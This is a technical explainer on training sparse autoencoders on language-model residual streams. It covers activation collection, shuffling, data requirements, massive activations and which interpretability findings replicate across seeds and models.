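# Training sparse autoencoders on residual stream activations, and which findings replicate

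## What a sparse autoencoder does to the residual stream

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger one as a weighted sum of a few directions, picked from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs on activations from language models, usually from a part of the model called the residual stream. The raw activations there are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that mean little to a person. Researchers hope the learned directions are easier to interpret. For example, one might be active on Arabic script and another on apostrophes.

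### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. Each block computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector. The running total is the residual stream, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

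Layers read the residual stream through matrices and write to it by addition, so its coordinate axes have no special status. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would give a model with identical behaviour, so there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons using it. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1, and just as many have yet to read from it.

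Models are usually thought to store features in superposition, meaning that they represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is some property of the input that the model keeps track of. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles, but far more that are almost at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can use these extra directions. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it represented more of them, using directions that overlapped. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like weak activity in its neighbours. But rare features are seldom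 active together, and a nonlinear function can filter out the small errors. A purely linear network never learned to represent the extra features.

If real models work this way, an activation vector x is approximately

x = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₘgₘ

where the g's are feature directions, m is much larger than n, and nearly all the coefficients a are zero for any given token. Finding both directions and coefficients from examples of x is a known problem, sparse dictionary learning. It looks hopeless at first, since it asks for a long vector given only a short one, and only the sparsity makes it solvable. Exact solutions are computationally intractable in general. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, chose the SAE, a weak approximate method, partly because it scales to billions of examples and partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the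 language model itself has no means of reading.

Superposition in language models remains a hypothesis, and the evidence people most often cite for it, polysemantic neurons, is weaker than it looks. These neurons respond to unrelated things; one that Bricken and colleagues examined responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. For example, the features might be orthogonal to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours a polysemantic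 neuron even without superposition.

### Encoding and decoding one vector

An SAE has two steps. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, they are

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets most entries to zero. In the simplest version, σ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent, a hidden unit of the SAE. The decoder adds up the columns of W_dec, each weighted by its latent's activation. Column i is the decoder direction of latent i. The dictionary width is the number of latents, and the expansion factor is the width divided by the dimension of x.

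Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

averaged over many tokens. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, S penalises activity among the latents, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. The early papers took S to be the L1 norm, which for non-negative activations is just their sum; some later designs count or cap the active latents instead. With an L1 penalty the decoder directions need a fixed length, normally 1. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every activation, lengthen every direction to compensate, and escape the penalty without becoming any sparser.

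A toy SAE has three input dimensions and five latents. Its encoder rows equal its decoder directions, each latent has a bias of −0.2, and there is no decoder bias. The activation vector is x = (−1.4, −1.7, 1.2).

| Latent | Decoder direction | Dot product with x | After the bias | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.4 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | −1.7 | −1.9 | 0 |
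| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | 0.06 | −0.14 | 0 |

Two latents are active, so the reconstruction is 1.0 × (0, 0, 1) + 2.0 × (−0.6, −0.8, 0) = (−1.2, −1.6, 1.0). It differs from x by (−0.2, −0.1, 0.2), a squared error of 0.09. The L1 norm of the activations is 3, so with λ = 0.01 the loss is 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12.

The bias is there to remove interference from other directions, such as latent 5's dot product of 0.06. It also lowers each of the two latents that belong in the sum by 0.2, which accounts for 0.08 of the 0.09 squared error. Training can reduce this error because each latent has its own bias and the encoder's rows need not equal the decoder directions.

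### The basic measures

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The toy vector has 2 active latents. In real SAEs, L0 is far smaller than the width. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists SAEs with L0 values from 10 to 150 and widths from about 16,000 to a million.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations, where the variance is the mean squared error from always guessing their mean. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than guessing the mean. If the activations had a variance of 6 and the squared error were always 0.09, as in the toy example, the FVU would be 0.09/6, or 0.015. Some papers report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU.

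One can measure how much an SAE's errors damage the language model by replacing the activation at some layer with the SAE's reconstruction, running the remaining layers, and recording how much the next-token prediction loss rises. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by ln(40/25), about 0.47 nats per token. The reconstruction therefore lost a lot of information, and the researchers acknowledged that their dictionaries missed part of what the layer carried.

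SAEs with similar FVU can raise the language model's loss by different amounts when their reconstructions are spliced in. Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVU for SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but the residual stream SAEs consistently raised the loss more. Their explanation is that one MLP or attention block contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a large relative error in that part leaves the total mostly intact, while an error in the stream itself affects everything downstream.

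Two kinds of latent need monitoring during training. A dead latent has not been active for a set number of tokens. With a ReLU, it then receives no gradient, so it tends to stay dead and take up an unused place in the dictionary. A dense latent is active on a large share of tokens, such as more than 10%, which fits poorly with the idea that features are rare and specific. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty aimed at these high-frequency latents.

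These numbers don't measure whether a latent corresponds to a feature. Early papers used "feature" for both, which made it easy to confuse "the SAE learned this direction" with "the language model uses this concept". Lieberum and colleagues used "latent" for a part of the SAE, which anyone can inspect, and "feature" for something the language model supposedly represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

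### Where the method came from

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, at the AI safety company Conjecture, posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions, and a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered those directions. Their results on the MLP activations of a small language model were inconclusive, and Sharkey later suspected that the SAEs had been undertrained. Two papers followed in autumn 2023. Cunningham and colleagues, with Sharkey supervising, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The SAE latents got higher automated interpretability scores than principal components or random directions, though the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. Bricken and colleagues,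 at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs on the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer.

The two 2023 recipes were similar in outline but differed a good deal in practice. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), by a member of the Pythia team, lists the differences. The Pythia team used one matrix for both encoder and decoder and trained on about 10 million tokens. Anthropic used separate matrices, trained on 8 billion tokens, and reset dead latents during training.

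Some of this reflects where in the model each team worked. MLP activations have just passed through a nonlinear function, which skews them towards positive values and makes individual neurons meaningful axes. Residual stream activations can be positive or negative. Lieberum and colleagues report that activation norms differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. This affects the choice of λ, because multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100 but the L1 penalty only by 10. A value of λ that gives good sparsity on an MLP layer may be far too weak or too strong on the residual stream, and a reconstruction error that does little harm in an MLP layer may do much more there.

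The best direct evidence that recipes do not transfer comes from applying a residual stream recipe to the MLP, not the reverse. Cunningham and colleagues found that sharing one matrix between the encoder and decoder did no harm on the residual stream but gave worse results on MLP data. Their recipe also produced so many dead latents on the MLP that, in a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret. Using separate matrices left more latents active.

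The case for using an SAE depends on where in the model it is applied. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, so the neurons are a serious alternative to an SAE on MLP layers. The residual stream has no obvious equivalent, since Cunningham and colleagues found its coordinate axes no more interpretable than random directions.

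### Three meanings of "replicate"

Claims that an SAE result "replicates" can refer to quite different tests.

The narrowest replication test uses the same method and data source but a new random seed, so training starts from different weights. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer that differed from the original only in its seed, then trained an SAE on it. The first SAE had a latent for Arabic script, and the second had one whose activations correlated with it at 0.91. This is a stricter test than retraining the SAE alone, because the language model's seed changes too. McDougall and colleagues released some of their SAEs in several seeds, which makes it possible to test the effect of changing only the SAE's seed.

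In an independent reimplementation, different people write their own code from the published description. This can expose bugs and unstated choices that rerunning the original code with a new seed would carry over. Conjecture's original code was proprietary, so *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) rebuilt the artificial-data experiment and published its own version. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai also replicated the experiment. These replications used artificial data, where the right answer is known, so they did not resolve the inconclusive language-model results.

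Testing a finding on a different model or scale helps show whether it generalizes. The two 2023 papers provide such a test for each other, since both found interpretable latents, one in a single-layer model and the other in models of 6 and 24 layers. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* calls the parallel work a form of replication, which is fair for the broad claim that SAEs find interpretable directions. The comparison is less useful for narrower claims because the model, the site, the amount of data and the code all differed. If the results had disagreed, nobody could have said which difference was responsible.

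## Collecting activations: text, buffers and shuffling

Before training an SAE, researchers run a language model over a large amount of text and collect its residual stream vectors to train on. Papers often give this step a few lines in an appendix, but it affects results. Two researchers once reached opposite conclusions about whether the same SAEs were good, only because they used text passages of different lengths.

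### From text to batches

The language model processes text in sequences of a fixed maximum length, called the context length. Papers differ in how they divide text into these sequences. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, truncated every document to 1,024 tokens. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) kept the first 256 tokens of each text and discarded shorter texts. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) joined documents end to end and split the result every 2,048 tokens, so one sequence can contain several unrelated texts.

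As the model runs, the code copies the residual stream vector at every token position of the chosen layer, then drops the vectors that would distort training. Lieberum and colleagues left out padding (filler that brings short sequences up to length) and the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a sequence. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that the vector at the first position is generally more than ten times as long as the others, so it would dominate the squared error.

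The remaining vectors go into a buffer, a pool in memory from which training draws its batches:

```
buffer = empty
repeat until the token budget is spent:
    if buffer is less than half full:
        while buffer is not full:
            seq  = next piece of text, up to the context length
            acts = residual stream at the chosen layer as the model reads seq
            add acts to buffer, leaving out padding and special tokens
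        shuffle buffer
    batch = take the next 4,096 vectors out of buffer
    update the SAE on batch
```

He and colleagues refill and reshuffle the buffer in this way at the halfway point, which mixes new vectors with those left from the previous load. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a variant for transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP block's output from its input. It keeps 512 random positions from each sequence and discards the rest. The buffer holds 163,840 positions, so a full one contains tokens from at least 320 sequences.

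### Streaming or storing

A residual stream vector in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 4,608 bytes, so a million tokens take 4.6 GB and 500 million take 2.3 TB. A million-token buffer fits in the memory of an ordinary workstation. The activations for 500 million tokens are too large for that but would fit on a single large hard drive. A training run of 500 million tokens is small by current standards.

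Lieberum and colleagues stored all their activations on disk for much larger runs. They trained each Gemma Scope SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens and saved activations at 4 bytes per number, which doubles the figure above. Eight billion tokens from one layer of the 2B model take about 74 TB. Across all the models, layers and sites, they wrote about 20 pebibytes (22,500 TB).

They stored activations on disk because they estimated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than running the language model over the same text once more. They trained many SAEs with different widths and sparsity settings on each set of activations, and wanted to be able to retrain at will. Disk speed then became the bottleneck. Training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed requires reading more than 1 GiB per second, so they built servers that read the data once and passed it to several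 training jobs.

He and colleagues streamed activations through a buffer instead, and could train an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter model with a single A100 GPU. They estimated that storing the activations would take about 2 TB and require read speeds of at least 500 MB per second. The drawback of streaming is that training another SAE on the same layer later means repeating all the language model's computation. One way to avoid this is to train several SAEs during the same pass. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes doing this for all the chosen layers at once, with a buffer of a million tokens. Streaming works well when researchers know in advance which SAEs to train, but storing the activations is better if they expect to keep changing the settings.

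### Why shuffling should help

Two tokens from the same passage usually share a language, topic and style, and the model represents these at both positions, so their activations are correlated. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this correlation as the average dot product between centred and scaled activations a given number of tokens apart. When Gemma 2 9B read text from The Pile, the correlation fell with distance, but more slowly in deeper layers. Removing the SAE latents that stayed active over long stretches of text reduced it. Correlated batches should therefore be a bigger problem for an SAE trained on a late layer than for one trained on an early layer.

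A batch of similar vectors gives a noisier estimate of which way to adjust the SAE. Suppose the gradients from two tokens of the same sequence have a correlation of ρ, and those from different sequences have none. By a standard result from survey statistics, a batch of n tokens is then worth about

n / (1 + ρs)

independent tokens, where s is the average number of other tokens in the batch from the same sequence. The table uses a batch of 4,096, a buffer of a million tokens and an invented ρ of 0.01.

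| Context length | Sequences in an unshuffled batch | Worth, unshuffled | Worth, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 32 | 1,800 | 4,070 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 360 | 3,930 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 190 | 3,780 |

Even a weak correlation between activations from the same sequence makes long unshuffled sequences very inefficient within a single step. But the SAE is eventually trained on the same data either way, and some of the noise averages out over many steps. A larger batch or a lower learning rate might have much the same effect as shuffling, so experiments are needed to determine how much shuffling matters.

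### The evidence on shuffling

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic considered shuffling important. Arthur Conmy tested this in 2023 with SAEs on the MLP of a one-layer transformer. The three SAEs he trained without shuffling were among the best, though he had expected them to do much worse. No other run beat any of them on both L0 and the share of the language model's loss that the reconstruction recovered.

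In this quick experiment, Conmy stopped many runs early and did not check whether the latents were interpretable. The data loader still shuffled the order of the documents, though not the tokens within them. An early result on another model was ambiguous. Conmy ranked shuffling last among five parts of the recipe, with a question mark, but did not recommend dropping it.

A few months later, Conmy co-authored a paper that reported the opposite. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) found that shuffling a million-activation buffer was important on Pythia-2.8B, but mentions this only in a footnote, without figures. Sequence length, a difference noted in the footnote, could explain the conflict. The 2023 test used sequences of 128 tokens, while the Pythia runs used 2,048. That fits the table above, where the longer sequences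 lose far more without shuffling. But the language model also changed, so sequence length is only the most likely explanation.

Later evidence on shuffling is indirect. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) fine-tuned SAEs partly to reduce how much their reconstructions changed the language model's predictions. This requires whole sequences in order, so the activations can't be shuffled. Batches of 2 and 32 sequences gave nearly the same scores on SAEBench, a suite of SAE tests. But these SAEs had already trained on shuffled activations, and the fine-tuning lasted only 25 million tokens. SAEs trained this way from start to finish did worse on several SAEBench measures. Karvonen suspected that correlated batches were the cause but didn't test this.

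Karvonen also cites Gemma Scope for the claim that shuffling improves performance, but Lieberum and colleagues report no comparison of shuffled and unshuffled activations in that paper. They shuffled in buckets of about a million activations, guessed that a perfect shuffle would add little, and invited others to check. There seems to be no published experiment that reports figures for residual stream SAEs trained with and without shuffling, with everything else held fixed. Most recipes shuffle anyway, which adds almost no overhead once a buffer is in place.

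### How many tokens, and how many different ones

The number of training tokens varies widely. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained the GPT-2 SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* on 300 million tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw their loss curves level off after just over a billion. Lieberum and colleagues used more tokens for wider SAEs, from 4 billion for about 16,000 latents to 16 billion for a million latents.

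These figures are the total number of vectors the SAE trains on, and until recently hardly anyone asked how many of them had to be unique. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. They kept the total budget fixed and varied the number of unique activations from the whole budget down to 1/128 of it, so training passed over the smallest sets 128 times.

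Very small sets did harm. With a budget of 128 million tokens and about 16,000 latents, a million unique activations gave an explained variance of 0.580, against 0.639 with no repeats. But the gain from more data soon ran out. At a budget of 1.28 billion, the smallest set that came within 0.005 of the best result was:

| Dictionary width | Unique activations needed | Passes over them |
|---|---|---|
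| 16k | 20 million | 64 |
| 32k | 40 million | 32 |
| 64k | 80 million | 16 |
| 128k | 160 million | 8 |

At 8,192 bytes per token for this model, the narrowest SAE needs about 164 GB of stored activations instead of 10.5 TB. One can therefore save a modest set of activations once and replay it, a compromise between streaming and storing activations on Gemma Scope's scale. The same pattern appeared at two other layers, in three Qwen3 models and with other sparsity mechanisms. Mathematical text required a set twice as large as Python code did.

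Repeats can refine what an SAE has learned about a feature, but they cannot supply a feature that is missing from the data. If a feature occurs on a fraction p of tokens, and tokens are independent, a set of U tokens misses it entirely with probability (1 − p)^U. For a feature on one token in 10 million, that is about 90% with a million tokens and 14% with 20 million. Koriagin and colleagues describe the value of repeats with a formula borrowed from language model training:

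N_eff = U [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Early repeats are worth nearly as much as new data, but N_eff can never exceed U(1 + R\*). The fitted R\* falls by about 30% each time the dictionary width doubles, so wider dictionaries benefit less from replay.

The threshold is based on explained variance, which depends mostly on common features. An SAE could miss many rare features without a visible drop in explained variance, as most SAEs did in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test. Koriagin and colleagues also found that automated interpretability scores stayed high and scores on classification tasks barely changed, but neither is a direct count of rare features. More unique text is still the safe choice for a researcher who wants rare features.

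### The GPT-2 discrepancy

Joseph Bloom released SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, trained on OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages. They reconstructed the activations well in Bloom's measurements, but Sam Marks got much worse results with the same SAEs. At layer 7, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction gave a prediction loss of 4.38, compared with roughly 3.3 for the unmodified model. At layer 1 the loss was 6.45, even though the SAE explained 95% of the variance.

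Bloom first guessed that Marks had used the wrong activations, a different dataset or heavily padded text. Marks confirmed that two software libraries gave identical activations, then repeated the test on OpenWebText and saw broadly the same problem. Bloom also got poor numbers with Marks's own SAEs, and for a while the cause seemed to be a mix-up over the decoder bias. Correcting the mix-up helped with some SAEs but not others, so it could not explain the problem.

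Logan Riggs plotted the loss at each token position and found why Bloom and Marks had got different results. Bloom had trained and evaluated the SAEs on contexts of 128 tokens, and their performance fell sharply beyond that point. Marks had tested them on longer texts, and reproduced Bloom's results after limiting the test to 128 tokens. They also disagreed on mean squared error, mostly because Bloom divided the error by the variance of the activations and Marks did not.

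Marks had also trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens, but on Pythia-70M, and those SAEs still worked on longer text. This is probably because the two models encode position differently. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position directly to the residual stream, so from token 129 onward the SAE's input contains position vectors that were absent from its training data. Pythia instead rotates vectors inside the attention blocks. Nobody in the exchange tested this explanation by retraining, and Marks also pointed to a difference in padding.

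Llama models use the rotating scheme too, and results from He and colleagues fit the explanation. They trained SAEs on 1,024-token sequences and tested them on 8,192-token documents. Reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was only 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55.

Short contexts also make an SAE's reconstructions look more accurate than they would on longer text. Gao and colleagues found later positions harder to reconstruct, perhaps because more features are active when the model has more text to use. Lieberum and colleagues found that the error of their residual stream SAEs rose steeply over the first few tokens and then levelled off slowly. An average over 128 tokens therefore gives more weight to the easy early positions than an average over 1,024. SAEs should be compared at the same context length, and anyone using an SAE on long documents should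 test it on long documents. Some newer SAEs are still trained on short contexts, including the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, which used sequences of at most 128 tokens.

### Which text

Most SAEs for base models, which have had no chat training, are trained on text similar to the model's pretraining data. He and colleagues used SlimPajama, a public mixture of web pages, code, books and papers, and kept its proportions. An SAE may perform poorly on kinds of text that are scarce in its training mixture. Lieberum and colleagues measured the rise in loss on different parts of The Pile and found it largest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. They suspected this was because their training text was mostly English.

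For a chat model, the obvious alternative is to collect activations on conversations. For their chat SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues only wrapped ordinary pretraining documents in the formatting that marks a user's question and the model's reply. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues took real user prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had each Gemma model write its own responses. They then used this data to fine-tune SAEs already trained on pretraining text. This brings the training activations closer to those the model produces in use, but it also assumes that base-model SAEs largely carry over to chat models. McDougall and colleagues do not compare the new data with the earlier formatting method, so the size of any gain is unknown.

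Cho, Oh and colleagues (*FaithfulSAE*, 2025) went further and used only text that the model had generated from a start token alone. They hypothesized that text unfamiliar to the model produces spurious latents, which vary between training runs. They trained SAEs with two seeds on each dataset, mostly on about 100 million tokens, and measured the sharing rate, which is the proportion of latents with a close match in the other SAE.

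Against instruction datasets, the model's own text did better on Pythia-2.8B, with a sharing rate of 29% compared with 13% to 22%. On Pythia-1.4B it tied with two of the three datasets, at about 71%. Against general text the advantage disappeared:

| Model | The Pile | FineWeb (web pages) | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 54.1% | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.8% | 57.9% | 55.2% |
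| Gemma 2 2B | 38.9% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2% | 22.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 9.4% | 9.1% |

The model's own text came last on four of the five models. Cho and colleagues write that it came last on all five, but in their own results it came slightly ahead of FineWeb on GPT-2. With one pair of seeds per cell, gaps of a percentage point or less mean little. Lack of variety may be one reason the generated text did poorly. The first words of the generated texts covered at most about a fifth of the vocabulary, and under 1% for Gemma.

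The same SAEs did better on another test, in which Cho and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the reconstructed activations. Classifiers that used reconstructions from SAEs trained on the model's own text were the most accurate in 12 of 18 comparisons. The training text that gives the most repeatable latents therefore may not preserve the most useful information.

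## Outlier activations and normalisation

Some models have outlier residual stream vectors at full stops and line breaks, as well as the very long one at the first token of a text. A few such tokens can make a mediocre SAE look almost perfect, and they can fill its list of most important latents with ones that another training run would not learn. Researchers can rescale, filter or remove these outliers before training, but these methods have different effects, and the best one depends on the language model.

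### Massive activations and attention sinks

Most of the extra length comes from a handful of huge values called massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a value of 2,622 in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2. The paper counts a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. A short text in LLaMA2-7B produces at most four massive activations among roughly 40,000 values, always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. GPT-2 has them only at the first token, while Mistral-7B also has them at other punctuation and at words like "and".

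These values hardly depend on the text and act as a constant in the model. Sun and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B's perplexity stayed at 5.47 when they set its four values to their averages, but went to infinity when they set them to zero.

The constant is closely tied to attention. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with no useful information to move still has to put its weight somewhere. Many heads put it on the first token, which is called an attention sink and contributes close to zero to the head's output. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama. The link is not strict, since *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an architectural change that suppresses massive activations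 but leaves the sinks in place.

Outlier activations have the largest effect on middle layers, where researchers often train SAEs. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), one or two early blocks add these extreme values to the residual stream, where they stay until late blocks cancel them by adding roughly opposite values.

### How a few tokens dominate the variance

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one very long vector is enough to make a single direction dominate. If M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the strongest direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If the first of 1,000 vectors is 100 times as long as each of the others, this lower bound is 10,000/10,999, or 91%. In Llama 3 8B, removing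 the first MLP block's output at the first token kept that token's vector within twice the length of the others, eliminated the attention sinks, and stopped the activations from collapsing onto one direction.

The first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, behaves in the same way. Suppose a share p of tokens lies a distance D from the rest along one direction, and all other variation adds up to a variance of s². That direction's share of the total variance is

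w = p(1 − p)D² / (p(1 − p)D² + s²)

With p = 1% and D = 100s, the share is 99%.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that PC1's share in the middle layers of ten models ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, it was 10% after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the eleventh. In untrained copies of Pythia-160M it never exceeded about 5%, so PC1's dominance comes from training.

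### Why variance explained is misleading

An SAE's error splits into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

FVU = w × FVU(along PC1) + (1 − w) × FVU(outside PC1)

SAEs usually reconstruct PC1 very well, because an error there is so costly. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs it contributed less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term gives

FVU(outside PC1) ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

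For GPT-2, the reported FVU is about 0.4% and w is about 0.97, so the SAE misses about 0.004/0.03, or 13%, of the variance outside PC1. With unrounded figures (0.443% and 0.9685), the result is 14.1%, which matches the direct measurement. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33% of the variance outside PC1.

The formula requires w and the FVU to come from the same tokens. It gives an upper limit, since any error along PC1 makes the true figure lower. For SAEs that reconstruct PC1 badly, one has to measure the error outside PC1 directly.

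Text length also changes the result, because short texts contain a larger proportion of first tokens. Delisle and Tan tested one released SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of 128 and 2,049 tokens. PC1's share of the variance was 88% on the short texts and 33% on the long ones, and the FVU rose from 2.4% to 11.9%. The SAE's error outside PC1, however, fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%.

A research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, independently found a similar mismatch. With eight active latents per token, SAEs explained 81% of the variance in a middle layer of Pythia-70M and 96% in Pythia-410M. But replacing the activations with their reconstructions multiplied the language model's loss by 1.66 in the smaller model and 1.77 in the larger one. The larger model's activations had about 18 times the variance, which made its errors look small. The difference in loss is less certain,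 because these SAEs were trained on only 10 million tokens. In a check with 32 active latents and ten times the data, the larger model did better on loss.

### Important latents that do not recur

Delisle and Tan also asked whether an SAE's most important latents reappear when training starts from a new seed. They trained TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active per token, here 64. Each SAE had a dictionary four times as wide as the activation dimension and was trained on 5 million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They ranked latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. The table shows sharing rates, usually from comparisons among five seeds.

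| Model | PC1's share of variance | Sharing, all latents | Sharing, top 50 | Top 50, PC1 removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 83.0% |
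| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The tenth model, Llama-3.1-70B, had two seeds. Its top 50 latents had a sharing rate of 38%, compared with 56% for all latents. Overall, the most important latents were less reproducible than latents in general in seven of the ten models. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for a random 50.

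This holds only at the very top of the ranking. GPT-2's top 150 latents recur about as often as latents in the dictionary overall, and its top 300 recur more often. Across all latents, importance and reproducibility have a weak positive correlation in every model. But researchers often pick latents from the top of such rankings, for example when tracing circuits.

This happens because an SAE can build the PC1 part of a vector, av, in many ways, where v is the PC1 direction and a is the size of that part. It can use one latent with decoder direction v, or two latents with directions 0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u, where u is any direction at right angles to v. If both latents have activation a, the u parts cancel and the sum is av. An SAE with another seed can learn a different u, at right angles to the first, and reconstruct the vector equally well with latents whose cosine similarity to the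 first pair is 0.25. Both solutions fit within TopK's limit on active latents, so training doesn't favour either one.

Ablation then exaggerates the importance of such latents. In the example, removing one of the pair causes a squared error of a², the same as removing both. Three quarters of that error lies along u, where the original vector had no component. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 latents of this kind in each model, about 1% of those active, and call them tiles. At most 2.6% of them recurred. In four of the affected models, removing only the part of each top latent outside PC1 caused 88–100% of the original rise in loss. The high scores therefore come mostly from broken cancellation and are weak evidence of which concepts the model uses.

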